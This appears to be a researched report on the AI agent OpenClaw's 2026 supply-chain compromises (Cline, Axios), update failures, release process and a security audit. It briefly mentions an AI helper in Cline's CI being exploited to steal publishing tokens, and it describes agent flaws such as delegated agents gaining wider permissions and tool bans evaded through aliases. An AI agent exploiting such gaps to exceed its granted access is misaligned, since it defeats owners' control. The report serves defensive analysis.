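- 1 January 2026: Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and e-mails Cline's security address.
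- 8 January to 7 February: he tries three more times, once by messaging the chief executive, and gets only a ticket number.
- 31 January to 3 February: Cline's nightly job fails in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache.
- 9 February: Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and begins replacing its tokens.
- 10 February: an anonymous e-mail tells Khan that stolen Cline tokens still work, and he forwards the warning.
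- 11 February: Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens.
- 17 February: the intruder publishes version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline publishes a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revokes the stolen token.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. Its staff checked their work on an npm page that showed no active tokens for the organization, but that page did not list the exposed token. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works.

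The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News. The damage could have been much greater, because the nightly job also held the tokens for Cline's code-editor extension, and Cline had recently announced 5 million installs. Cline had replaced the extension's tokens correctly, and its audit found no unauthorized versions of the extension.

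Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release and found no change except the version number and the added script. The script contained no command to start OpenClaw or connect it to an account. Cline says the unwanted installation "does not pose a security risk". This is reasonable for a copy that nobody started, but anyone who later ran it without updating would have been using a program with many known flaws.

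It isn't clear who was responsible. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* blames a bug hunter using the account name glthub-actions, who had found Khan's test code before Khan published his report. The payload was harmless, which fits that explanation, but Cline's post-mortem doesn't name anyone.

Cline has removed the AI helper and no longer uses cached files in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also moved to trusted publishing, in which npm verifies the build job that submits a release instead of accepting a stored token. Cline therefore has no long-lived token to steal, and each version carries provenance, a record of where and how it was built. An expert quoted by The Hacker News advised maintainers to also disable publishing with ordinary tokens, because a stolen token still works otherwise.

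### The Axios compromise

That route was still open in Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, when attackers targeted the library six weeks later. The two release lines they altered normally had over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Google's account of the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026).

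The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his description. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles. During a video meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be a missing part of the meeting software, which gave the attackers control of his computer and access to his npm account.

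At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published Axios 1.14.1, and about 40 minutes later they published an altered version of the older line. Each had one new dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose postinstall script downloaded a backdoor for the user's operating system and then tried to erase the evidence. When users began reporting the problem on GitHub, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another Axios developer contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15. Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

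ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk* (2026) reports that an automated scanner from the security company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js at 00:05. By Saayman's timeline, that was 16 minutes before the package became part of Axios, but npm did not remove it until 03:29, so the warning could help only people whose own tools acted on it.

Axios already used trusted publishing for its current release line. According to Endor Labs, a verified build job published the genuine 1.x versions, while the attackers published theirs by hand with a stolen token. npm accepted the malicious version even though it matched no code in the Axios repository. VentureBeat (2026) concluded that npm's recent security reforms had left the maintainer's account as a single point of failure.

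### Whether the malware reached OpenClaw users

Steinberger later wrote in *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week* (2026) that OpenClaw did not directly depend on Axios. Zheng and colleagues write that the attack affected environments where people ran OpenClaw. Both can be true, because installing a program also installs the packages its dependencies need.

The security company SlowMist found such an indirect route in the npm release of OpenClaw 2026.3.28, according to ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog*. That release included an optional dependency that accepted any 1.x version of Axios from 1.7.4 upward, so during the attack npm could have installed the malicious 1.14.1. SlowMist judged that people who built OpenClaw from source were safe, because the project's lock file, a list of exact package versions, specified older copies of Axios.

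ThreatBook provides direct evidence that such exposure led to infections. Its monitoring software, OneSEC, detected the malicious code running during OpenClaw installations on Windows and macOS. Zheng and colleagues appear to rely on this finding, though they describe OneSEC as a security firm. ThreatBook doesn't report how many machines were affected or which OpenClaw package their owners were installing.

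Outside publishers had released their own versions of OpenClaw on npm, and some contained the same malware as the bad Axios versions. JFrog's *Cross-Platform Threat* lists four versions of @shadanai/openclaw and one of @qqbrowser/openclaw-qbot. GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026) says the malicious code was embedded in @shadanai/openclaw itself, so removing the bad Axios versions from npm would not have made it safe. Some of ThreatBook's detections may have come from these packages.

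The evidence therefore supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that the attack reached OpenClaw users, but not that it reached many of them. The Openclaw Newsletter reported more than 1.6 million weekly npm downloads in early April. If these were spread evenly, there would be about 28,000 downloads every three hours. Probably far fewer owners were infected, because download counts exceed the number of people who install the program.

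JFrog advises users to turn off install scripts, which would have stopped this malware from running during installation. But some legitimate packages need their scripts to work, so a program with many dependencies is harder to install this way.

### Moving functions out of OpenClaw's core

Steinberger wrote that attacks like this one had made the danger of a large dependency tree feel "a lot less theoretical". The maintainers began moving chat channels, connections to model providers, document readers and other optional features out of OpenClaw's core and into plugins. They had also been trying to make the program smaller for other reasons, including clearer boundaries between its parts.

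According to *npm openclaw 2026.4.24* (2026), a copy of that version's release notes, the developers moved PDF reading and image processing into plugins, so the core no longer needed the libraries for either. OpenClaw also stopped installing a package for running language models locally unless the owner asked for it. For one small web server, they replaced an outside package with functions already built into Node.js, the software that runs OpenClaw.

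Moving a feature should reduce risk because owners who don't use it no longer have to install its packages. If a PDF library depends on ten other packages, an owner who never gives the agent a PDF can avoid all 11, along with their install scripts and the risk that someone steals a publisher's account. This particularly helps with packages that contain code compiled for one type of machine, since they often need install scripts.

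The benefit is smaller for an owner who uses many features. Plugins run as part of OpenClaw, so a malicious package in one can do as much harm as it could in the core. Separate plugins also mean more downloads to protect. Version 2026.4.24 therefore pinned an official plugin for the chat service WeCom to one exact npm version and checked that its files were intact. The developers also added a report that identifies risky dependencies and those with no recorded owner.

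OpenClaw does not appear to have published dependency counts from before and after the change, so we can't say how much smaller the program became. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Review Request*, a packaging review of version 2026.5.4, still found 200 or more bundled Node.js packages, and owners had to trust the publisher of each one.

### The earlier trouble with version 2026.4.5

OpenClaw's handling of plugins had already caused problems in early April. According to the newsletter, version 2026.4.5 removed several old setting names and reorganized the agent, gateway and plugin systems. It also added features, including three video-generation services listed in *npm openclaw 2026.4.5* (2026).

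Wu Long's *The Release That Broke Everything* collects complaints from OpenClaw's issue tracker. A Mac Mini owner reported 103 OpenClaw processes, up from about eight, and response times of more than two minutes, up from a hundredth of a second. Each worker process was loading every plugin, a job the gateway should have done once. On Windows, the program could run out of memory for nested function calls before it started. Some Linux users saw raw tool calls in their chats instead of formatted results, although the tools still worked.

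Another user restarted the gateway ten times in eight hours. The user complained, among other things, that new security checks broke a working home-network setup and came with no instructions for changing it, and that the Doctor command failed to fix the problems it reported.

Other entries in the tracker support part of this account. The newsletter's summary for 6 April lists a report of plugins registering several times during startup (issue 61756) and another of a gateway that took about four minutes to start (issue 61278). The slow start had a different cause, a set of startup tasks that the gateway had to finish first. Neither summary includes the user's version number, so the reports are better evidence that startup was fragile than that version 2026.4.5 caused every fault. Wu Long's explanation that the project had not tested Windows memory limits is an inference from the crash.

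### How versions 2026.4.24 to 2026.4.29 failed

The larger failure began around version 2026.4.24. Gateways slowed down, some installations got stuck repairing plugins, and connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp became unreliable. In his 5 May apology, Steinberger wrote that by version 2026.4.29 nobody could dismiss the problems as "a few weird installs".

He blamed several faults that made each other worse. The developers had separated some plugins from the core but still shipped others with it in the OpenClaw package. Those bundled plugins could arrive without the outside libraries they needed. OpenClaw was supposed to find and install the missing libraries, a process the release notes call dependency repair.

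Suppose an owner updates OpenClaw and restarts the gateway. The gateway finds the Telegram plugin, but one of the plugin's libraries is missing, so it tries to install the library before continuing. If the download fails, or the library ends up in a folder the plugin doesn't search, the gateway still can't find it at the next startup and tries to install it again. The owner sees only that the agent has stopped answering on Telegram.

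Two other faults made recovery harder. ClawHub's descriptions of plugin packages were still changing, so the installer had no stable basis for choosing what to fetch. The gateway also did too much work at startup, so even a complete installation could be slow.

Automatic repair also weakened part of the security case for plugins. The maintainers wanted fewer packages to run code during installation, but a repair could download packages when the gateway started. Restarting the gateway during an attack like the one on Axios might have installed a malicious version of a package without the owner's knowledge. Steinberger mentions no such case in his account.

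The next releases mixed repairs with new features, so an owner who wanted only the repairs had to accept both. *npm openclaw 2026.4.25* (2026) lists fixes for installations, updates and plugin libraries alongside web notifications and changes to browser automation. Version 2026.4.29 included more work on slow startup and dependency repair. According to *npm openclaw 2026.4.29* (2026), it also expanded the agent's memory into a wiki about people and added setup for NVIDIA's models.

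Recovery continued into May. Version 2026.5.2 improved plugin repair and reduced startup work, and version 2026.5.3 postponed more tasks until after the gateway was ready (*npm openclaw 2026.5.3*, 2026). It also stopped restoring earlier settings automatically when it found invalid ones. The gateway now will not start until the owner corrects the invalid settings or runs Doctor. This is less convenient, but it prevents the program from silently restoring permissions that the owner has since removed.

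After Steinberger's apology, Doctor, the tool that owners were supposed to use for recovery, caused another failure. In version 2026.5.5, its repair command changed some valid settings for logging in through a ChatGPT account into settings that required an API key, a separate credential for programs. Owners without a key could lose access to their model. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw v2026.5.6* (2026) reports that the maintainers reversed part of the change the next day.

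### The security cost of unreliable updates

An owner who has lost an evening to a bad update has reason to put off the next one, even if it contains a security fix. Some owners return to an older version, which can bring back flaws that the maintainers have already fixed.

*When Startup Checks Lie* (Cai, 2026) describes one such decision. Version 2026.4.1 installed normally and passed its immediate health checks but failed in everyday use, so Cai went back to version 2026.3.28, which contained a high-severity flaw fixed in 2026.3.31. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41396*, a file in the agent's workspace could change the folder from which OpenClaw loaded its trusted plugins. Anyone who controlled that file could therefore add a malicious plugin. Cai understandably wanted a working agent, but the older version could have been more dangerous for an owner who opened untrusted projects.

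Owners who stayed on a version from early April were exposed to other flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) describes a critical one in versions before 2026.4.15. If an owner replaced a gateway token that OpenClaw read from a separate secret store, the running gateway could keep accepting the old token. Replacing tokens was the standard advice after the January flaw, so an owner who followed it could still have left a thief with access.

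How much protection owners lost depended on how far back they had to go to find a version that worked. Someone who went only from 2026.4.24 to 2026.4.23 lost much less, because the earlier version already had the allowlist for settings that the model may change, and the Claw Chain fixes had appeared by the same day.

Waiting before installing an update can also protect users. Wu Long recommends a delay of 48 to 72 hours, which would have avoided both hijacked packages, since npm offered the bad Axios versions for about three hours and the bad Cline version for about eight. But OpenClaw releases so often that anyone following this rule would nearly always be at least one version behind. A short delay makes sense for new features but is riskier for a fix to a flaw that attackers already know how to exploit, and owners can't easily delay one without the other when a release contains both.

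Nobody appears to have measured how many owners delayed updates or returned to an older version because of the April failures. Steinberger wrote that "people downgraded" but gave no number. Internet scans that recorded version numbers before and after April could show whether owners fell behind on updates, at least on machines the scans can reach. A survey would be needed to find out whether they did so for fear of another failure.

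Rolling back can also create new faults. OpenClaw's rollback guidance describes an older gateway that can't communicate with a newer program still running on the same system. Owners then have to find and replace the mismatched parts, which makes it harder to return quickly to an older version.

### Too much work for one person

Steinberger attributed the failures partly to how the project was organized. He wrote that OpenClaw was "still too founder-driven": "Too much release, review, packaging and support work ..." He also said he had underestimated how hard it would be to separate the plugins.

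The release notes show that he was not doing all the programming. Most of the entries about dependencies and plugin setup in version 2026.4.24 thank Vincent Koc. Many other contributors appear in the same notes, so the project was probably short of people to check how their changes worked together and decide whether a version was ready. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew in The Information, describes volunteers trying to keep up with the demands of a product that companies wanted to rely on.

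Relying on one person is also a security risk. In the Axios attack, the attackers needed to deceive only one maintainer to publish malware to millions of users. Nobody had stolen Steinberger's credentials when OpenClaw had its problem in April, but a tired or hurried reviewer can let a dangerous change through even without an attacker.

Steinberger said the foundation was hiring a team with OpenAI's help and would change how it made releases. He also promised to announce a long-term support version later in May. The first extended-stable version was 2026.6.33, according to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*. More staff could share the reviewing, but the April releases also needed someone with the authority to hold back new features until the plugins worked.

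## OpenClaw's release process since mid-2026, step by step

By July 2026, three months after the failed April releases, OpenClaw's maintainers had a long written procedure for getting a version from the main code to users. The fullest public description is the release checklist as of 8 July. The *Release policy* as of 23 November changes several rules, including the one on vulnerable dependencies. The table follows a regular version through the process under the November rules, with details from the July checklist where the November policy gives none.

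| Step | Main checks | What stops the release | What maintainers only record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release branch | Tests of the main code | Nothing | Test failures on main |
| Generated checks | Version numbers, plugin lists and settings descriptions match the code | A mismatch | |
| Dependency evidence | Outside packages | Known malware | Known vulnerabilities and wider dependency risks |
| Full Release Validation | Tests, installations, upgrades, chat services, performance | A failed or missing required test, with narrow exceptions | Tests outside the chosen profile |
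| Beta | Trial by early users | A fault that maintainers decide to fix first | Tests postponed until stable |
| Publication | Signed tag, tested files, approval | A failure in any of these | Delays on ClawHub or in the phone and desktop apps |
| Verification after publishing | The package installs from npm with its plugin files | A failure stops promotion | Test results, attached to the release |
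| Promotion to stable | Full validation of this version | Missing or failed validation | |
| Closeout | Main contains the released fixes; a recent rollback drill | Nothing, because users already have the version | A manifest of the release |

### Preparing a candidate

Maintainers start by copying the main code to a release branch, where they can test and repair one version while other developers keep changing main. In July they checked that main was passing most of its tests before they made the copy. By November they no longer waited for this, which is reasonable because the branch goes through its own tests.

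They then write the changelog, set the version number and run a program that regenerates files derived from the code, such as the list of plugins and the description of valid settings. Another program looks for mismatches. One check rejects any package that lacks the Control UI's files, "so we do not ship an empty browser dashboard again" (July checklist).

An automated job checks the npm package's outside dependencies before the package is built. In July, a known vulnerability listed in npm's advisories stopped the release, but three wider reports did not. These covered risks in the dependencies' own requirements, who was responsible for each package and what it installed, and what had changed since the previous release. Maintainers attached the results to the release on GitHub so that anyone investigating an incident could see what the version contained.

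OpenClaw had changed its rule on vulnerabilities by 12 October, according to that day's version of its *Release policy*. Maintainers now record vulnerabilities of any severity, publish the version, and fix the dependency in the main code afterwards. Only known malware still stops a release. A separate daily audit continues to flag vulnerable packages for the maintainers.

The policy gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is that a program with hundreds of dependencies will often have an open advisory for one of them, perhaps in a function it never uses. A strict gate could delay an urgent security fix because of an unrelated minor flaw. But the new rule makes no exception for critical flaws, so users can receive a version that the maintainers knew contained one. A gate for critical flaws only, with a documented way to override it, would have avoided most of the delays with less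 risk.

The malware check can only stop packages that somebody has already identified as malicious, and the altered versions of Axios were on npm for just three hours.

### Full Release Validation

The largest set of checks is called Full Release Validation. In July it had four parts:

- **Vitest** runs the ordinary test suite on the source code.
- **Docker** installs and runs the package in containers.
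- **QA Lab** gives the agent set tasks and tests it in live Telegram and Matrix chats.
- **Package** tests the installable file itself, including updates, restarts and plugin repairs.

The upgrade tests were a direct response to the kind of failure seen in April. For a stable release, they upgraded to the candidate from each of the four latest stable versions and from three older ones: 2026.4.15, 2026.4.23 and 2026.5.2. By November, a full run also had to pass nine combinations of installation and upgrade tests across Linux, Windows and macOS. Stable versions also need longer-running tests and performance checks. In July, a beta could go out with only the package checks and a warning.

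OpenClaw validates one exact commit and the package files built from it. According to OpenClaw's *Top-level stages*, the system records the identity of those files so that the publishing job can release the same bytes. If maintainers rebuilt the package after testing, a changed dependency or a compromised build machine could introduce untested changes.

Large test suites often contain flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, and a hurried team may be tempted to rerun them until they pass. According to OpenClaw's *Full release validation*, the system never reruns a failed job automatically. The person leading the release must decide whether each failure is a real fault or a flake. A flake can be rerun at most twice, and the record keeps the original failure.

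On 12 October, a waiver could not excuse a failed test. Two weeks later, OpenClaw's *Evidence to keep* allowed waivers for tests that use Telegram or a live model provider, since an outage at another company can make those tests fail. A waiver is a reviewed entry in the release tools' code that names the version, the test and the reason. The list of waivers is empty by default. Nobody can waive the tests for package integrity, installation, upgrades or performance, and a skipped test does not count as a pass.

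### Human decisions and security review

No step in the public procedure requires a person to review the version for security. The release lead classifies failed tests, maintainers review waivers, and an authorized person approves publication. That approval grants permission to use the publishing system, but the procedure doesn't require the approver to read the code or look for new risks.

Developers may still review individual changes before merging them, and the maintainers have a private runbook that could require further checks. But a version could pass every public step without anyone having considered its security as a whole.

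Full Release Validation is much better at finding broken installations, the main problem in April, than at finding unsafe designs that work as intended. It would have passed the early Telegram adapter, whose test checked that it accepted senders by username.

### Publication and promotion

The publishing job first verifies the signature on the release tag, a label that ties a version number to one commit, and refuses unsigned tags. It then publishes the official plugins to npm, followed by OpenClaw itself, so that a new version should not arrive before the plugins it needs. Publication on ClawHub runs separately and can't delay the npm release. The phone and desktop apps may also appear later.

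Maintainers never replace a published version or its tag. If 2026.11.3 were faulty, the fix would be released under a new number. The test results and checksums therefore continue to match the files they describe, and an owner who reports a problem in 2026.11.3 has the same code as everyone else on that version. It also means maintainers can't quietly correct a bad release, so owners who have installed it must update to get the fix.

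OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades* says releases carry npm provenance and attestations from Sigstore, a public service for signing software, under the OpenClaw Foundation's identity. These records wouldn't reveal a harmful change made to the source code before the build.

In July, OpenClaw published new versions through npm's trusted publishing, but moving an npm label such as "latest" from one version to another still required a stored token, which the project kept in a separate repository. Anyone who stole the token might have been able to direct new users to an old version with known flaws.

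After publication, another job installs the package from npm into an empty folder. It checks that the plugins' files are present, because a package can work on a developer's machine and still be incomplete on npm. A version that fails can't move to the stable channel. Final versions usually go to beta first, and promotion moves the "latest" label to the same package without changing its version number. Maintainers can also publish straight to stable, and users can then install the version before this check finishes.

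During closeout, maintainers copy any fixes made on the release branch back to main. Without this step, a security fix made late in testing could be missing from the next version. Maintainers also make the changelogs match and attach a final manifest to the GitHub release.

### Rollback drills and newer databases

Under the July checklist, closeout also depends on a rollback drill, presumably a rehearsal of withdrawing a bad release and returning to an earlier one, though the details are private. Maintainers cannot complete a manual closeout if the latest drill is more than 90 days old or there is no record of one. An automatic closeout stops without completing if it finds no drill settings.

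Because this happens after publication, an overdue drill doesn't keep a version from users. The rule gives maintainers a reason to keep practicing, but it doesn't establish that any particular version can be rolled back safely. At the release pace described below, dozens of versions could come out between two drills.

Owners can't always go back to an older version. OpenClaw keeps its working data in SQLite databases, one for the whole installation and one for each agent. A new version may change how a database is organized, and an older version could then misread or damage it. Each build therefore won't open a database newer than itself. The updater also won't install an older version if that version's package indicates that it can't read the owner's databases. If an old package lacks this information, the updater can't check it in advance.

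Suppose an update converts an owner's database and also breaks Telegram. If the owner reinstalls the previous version, it won't open the converted database. The owner can wait for a fix or restore a backup made before the update, which would lose any later conversations. Going back would be much easier if the update had not changed the database's structure.

This rule protects data and makes it harder to return to a version with known flaws, as Cai did in April. But it also makes a bad update more serious, which could lead cautious owners to wait longer before installing the next one. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* reduces that risk by checking more of the installation before a restart. The update now stops and gives repair instructions if, for example, memory components are missing or changes to command approvals are unfinished.

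### The four channels

OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes four streams that users can follow:

| Channel | What the user receives | Testing | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The regular release that npm labels "latest" | Full validation, with longer-running and performance tests | Most users |
| Extended-stable | An older month's gateway with later fixes | Validation at the stable level | Users who prefer fewer changes and will install updates themselves |
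| Beta | The newest beta, or the stable release if that is newer | Often less than stable | Testers |
| Dev | The current main code | Development tests, without the release steps | Developers, but not on gateways in regular use |

The updater is stricter with extended-stable than with beta. It looks up the exact version that npm lists for the channel and verifies it. If the information is missing or inconsistent, the update fails instead of falling back to another channel. Extended-stable covers the gateway, official plugins and Docker images but not the phone or desktop apps.

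Moving from stable to extended-stable usually means installing an older version. The updater asks for confirmation, and the database rule may prevent the move. Choosing extended-stable when first installing OpenClaw is therefore easier than switching to it after a bad experience with stable.

### How fixes reached version 2026.6.33

The maintainers built the first extended-stable version, 2026.6.33, from 2026.6.11, a regular release of 30 June that focused on reliability. OpenClaw's *v2026.6.11* (2026) lists fixes for misplaced replies, stuck messages and failed model setup. The maintainers then added security and reliability fixes from later code. Regular releases have a final number below 33, so an owner can tell from the number whether a version is regular or extended-stable.

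Under the July checklist, the June line could not open until main contained a July release. The first July release was 2026.7.1, and OpenClaw's *v2026.7.1* (2026) is dated 13 July. If the maintainers followed this rule, users had been running 2026.6.11 for about two weeks before 2026.6.33 appeared, which left some time for faults in the base version to emerge.

Version 2026.7.1 also overhauled the Control UI and the setup process. An owner on the June line could avoid those changes and still receive fixes written after them. As an invented example, suppose developers discover in July that a chat adapter accepts a blank password:

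1. They correct the check in the main code, which already contains July's new features.
2. A maintainer copies only that correction to the June branch.
3. If the surrounding code has changed since June, the maintainer rewrites the correction to fit the older version.
4. The maintainer runs the tests on the June branch and publishes the result as 2026.6.34.

Backporting can go wrong at the third step. A fix may rely on code that did not exist in June, and if developers removed a flaw by redesigning a whole component, there may be no small fix to copy. The announcement of 2026.6.33 doesn't name the fixes in that release, so readers can't tell from it how much rewriting the fixes needed.

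OpenClaw promised to support each release line until the next one appears, and for at least one month. During that time, an extended-stable installation can show a notice about a new version but never installs it, so the owner has to run the update command.

An owner who installed 2026.6.33 in July and ignored every notice would have stayed on that exact version and missed any later fixes for the June line. Under the policy as of November, that line would have retired once main moved to an August version, the first of which, 2026.8.1, came out on 30 August. By November the owner would have been running a June version with no new fixes since July, while researchers kept publishing details of flaws. The update command would still work, but it would install several months of changes at once.

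Extended-stable is therefore a good choice for someone who reads the notices or has an administrator who does. Someone who wants to install an agent and forget about it would probably be safer on stable with automatic updates turned on. They may have to turn these on themselves, because automatic updates were off by default when OpenClaw introduced them in February.

### What the November 2026 releases show

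The release notes for 2026.11.3 and 2026.9.37, the two versions of 10 November, provide some evidence of whether maintainers followed this procedure. Both sets of notes, collected by Releasebot, link to runs of the package checks, Full Release Validation, plugin publication and npm publication, and to a longer test report. Outsiders can therefore inspect a public record of the main steps.

The records also show some irregularities. For 2026.11.3, the npm publication link leads to a second attempt, so the first one probably failed. Judging by GitHub's run numbers, this publication job began before the one for plugins, although plugins are supposed to come first. The second attempt may have run after the plugins were ready, or the maintainers may have been using a recovery procedure, so this is weak evidence that anyone broke the rule. The notes for both versions list a Telegram test of the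 published package as "not supplied". That test was optional in July, and validation includes another Telegram test before publication.

Neither set of verification links includes a rollback drill or a security review by a person.

Version 2026.9.37 was an exception to the usual support rule. By 10 November the main code had reached November versions, so the supported extended-stable line should have been October's. The maintainers still published a fix for the retired September line, "by explicit maintainer decision". The policy allows this if someone records a reason and a person approves it. The fix helped owners still on the September version, though they could not have relied on getting it.

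The notes also list features in the September line, such as support for new models, although the original announcement mentioned only security and reliability fixes. Supporting a new model may be a small change, but each exception makes the channel less conservative than owners were told.

The two November versions shared only two pull requests, the fix for saved device certificates and a repair to the update process. The fix that stops helper programs from inheriting unrelated gateway secrets is listed for 2026.11.3 but not for 2026.9.37. The September code may not have had that flaw, or the maintainers may not have backported the fix. Owners can't tell which from the notes, yet this is the main thing those on an older version need to know about each security fix.

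The release process takes a lot of work to run, and more checks mean more code that can fail during an urgent release. Releasebot lists six updates to the release tools on 10 and 11 November, including a fix for a publishing program that could get stuck waiting for itself.

### Release size and frequency

Releases vary widely in size. Version 2.0 had nearly 1,000 contributors, more than 500 of them new to the project, according to the newsletter *openai cuts off cursor*. The next version, 2026.9.1, contained 1,186 pull requests, while 2026.9.37 had 28 and 2026.11.3 had 34. One person could read those 34 in less than six hours at ten minutes each, so a security review of every small release would be practical, at least for a funded team.

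The last number in a regular version counts the releases in that month. If the maintainers skipped no numbers, they made 11 regular releases in June and three in the first ten days of November, or about one every three days in both periods. Releases have stayed frequent despite the many checks the new procedure added, though they are slightly slower than before version 2.0, when there was one every two days.

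### The maturity scorecard

OpenClaw announced a public scorecard together with extended-stable releases. The scorecard divides the program into 50 "surfaces", such as the gateway, Discord or the Android app, and rates each for quality and completeness. The ratings draw on open issues, comparisons with similar services and human judgment. A surface can be rated experimental, alpha, beta, stable or one grade above stable.

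The scorecard separately reports coverage, the share of listed features that OpenClaw's tests have exercised. The project aims for end-to-end tests, which try a feature as a user would, to cover more than 90% of stable features.

It had not met this goal at the last published measurement. Three versions of OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* report the following totals for the whole program:

| Test run | Features covered | Share |
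|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2026 | 20 of 1,675 | 1.2% |
| 2 August 2026 | 133 of 2,002 | 6.6% |
| 24 September 2026 | 424 of 2,028 | 20.9% |

These totals include experimental features, to which the goal does not apply. Adding up only the seven surfaces rated stable in both August and November gives a fairer comparison:

| Stable surface | Covered in August | Covered in September |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 5 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
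| Gateway | 11 of 105 | 54 of 111 |
| Discord | 6 of 39 | 6 of 39 |
| Linux and macOS gateway hosts | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Android and iOS apps | 0 of 25 | 0 of 24 |
| Total | 22 of 276 (8%) | 83 of 281 (30%) |

Coverage of stable features nearly quadrupled in less than eight weeks but was still only a third of the goal. By 24 November, the scorecard listed coverage as "unscored" and the September run as historical, because the feature list had changed since then. Coverage may have improved a great deal in October and November, but no published figure shows this.

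The scorecard counts only evidence linked to its own list of features, so features it shows as uncovered may still have been tested by OpenClaw's ordinary code tests or the installation checks in Full Release Validation. For the same reason, a version can pass validation while most of the features on the scorecard remain uncovered.

A stable rating doesn't depend on coverage either, so it doesn't mean that an app has been thoroughly tested. In June, OpenClaw rated its Android app alpha and its iOS app experimental. By August, it rated both stable, although their coverage was zero. Each scored exactly 80%, the minimum for that grade. Both apps had received major updates in July and may well have improved.

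The surface for security, login, device pairing and secrets is rated beta, so the 90% goal doesn't apply to it. In September, tests covered six of its 42 features. They covered none of the features for pairing devices (11), controlling who can send messages (three) or deciding which plugins to trust (two). Faults in these functions had caused many of the advisories in OpenClaw's first months.

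## The Trail of Bits audit and the release of OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's public release procedure doesn't require anyone to review the security of a whole version. In summer 2026, however, the security company Trail of Bits carried out what OpenClaw called a broad audit, under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program for open-source projects. Most users received the resulting fixes in OpenClaw 2.0, along with thousands of other changes.

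### How the auditors worked

*Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 22 June, describes the usual procedure. Engineers first ask the maintainers where help would be most useful, then search the code with OpenAI's models. Before reporting findings to the maintainers, the engineers reproduce them, compare them with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and correct the severity ratings. They also write patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

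One of the program's search methods starts from old vulnerabilities. Software extracts the pattern behind each published flaw, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for the same pattern elsewhere. Other AI agents try to reject each result as false or already known, and an engineer checks the rest. This method would suit OpenClaw, whose advisories often describe flaws that repeat earlier mistakes. ClawBeat mentions only "Codex-assisted workflows", so the auditors may have used other methods.

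The engineers' checks matter because, as Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports, AI models rate everything as critical unless they receive explicit guidance. Written security documentation for PyCA, a Python cryptography project, greatly reduced false findings. OpenClaw's SECURITY.md probably helped in the same way. But auditors who followed it would also have excluded leaks between people who share a gateway, so the audit's total may omit problems that matter to some users.

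The program's standard offer is one engineer for one week, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. OpenClaw may have received more.

### What the auditors found

ClawBeat's AI-generated summary of the project's recap reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The findings were recorded in 27 private advisories, and ClawBeat does not explain why there were three more advisories than vulnerabilities.

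Assuming each vulnerability had its own advisory, 89% of the advisories described a confirmed flaw. By comparison, OpenClaw published only 41% of the reports it received in the first four months of 2026. Confirming a report and publishing it are slightly different decisions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that checking findings before submission saves maintainers a lot of work.

About 8% of the flaws found in the audit were high severity, whereas about a third of the 446 flaws in OpenClawBench, which earlier researchers had found, were high or critical. Months of repairs may have removed many of the worst problems. The auditors may also have given flaws lower ratings, since correcting inflated severity was part of their job.

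OpenAI sponsored the audit, employs OpenClaw's creator and supports its foundation, so it had an interest in a good result. That is little reason to doubt the flaws that the maintainers confirmed, but it matters more when judging the finding that there were no critical flaws.

### Four faults that recurred

ClawBeat lists three recurring faults and a lesson about access that an owner has withdrawn. The examples below are invented. The related fixes come from the security notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, which do not credit them to the audit.

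The limits on a request can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Suppose Maria lets Tom ask her agent about her calendar but not send mail. Tom asks it to arrange a lunch, and the agent passes the job to a second agent. If the second agent starts with Maria's permissions, it can send invitations from her account. In version 2.0, scheduled and delegated work keeps the limits of the request that started it. However, OpenClaw acknowledges that while a guest session that requires a sandbox gets a separate one, the program doesn't set up the same boundary for any further sessions that the guest's session creates.

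A ban on a tool can fail if it compares only names and the tool has more than one. For example, if "send-mail" is banned but another part of the program calls the same tool "mail", the agent can still use it under that name. OpenClaw 2.0 applies a gateway's ban to all of a tool's aliases.

OpenClaw 2.0 reduced but did not eliminate the risk that a file changes између a security check and the action that follows it. For example, if a user approves a script and another program replaces it before it runs, the approval covers instructions the user has never seen. Version 2.0 checks that the script's contents still match what the user reviewed, but it doesn't check other files that the script loads. OpenClaw also still checks file links in a separate step before it opens a file, so a path can change in between. Two of the Claw Chain flaws that Cyera reported in April depended on a gap of this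 kind.

A running task can keep its access after the owner withdraws it. For example, Tom starts a long copying job from his phone, and Maria then removes the phone from her list of paired devices. If OpenClaw checks permission only when a job starts, the copying continues. Version 2.0 ends a removed device's connection and its access to background workers. But withdrawing a standing approval for a scheduled task takes effect only when the task next starts a command.

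An earlier flaw involved the same fault with secrets, which work like passwords. OSV's *CVE-2026-53830* (2026), published ten days before OpenAI announced the program, describes how OpenClaw could keep accepting old secrets for incoming Slack and Zalo events after the owner had reloaded its secrets. An owner who had replaced a stolen secret could reasonably have believed the thief no longer had access.

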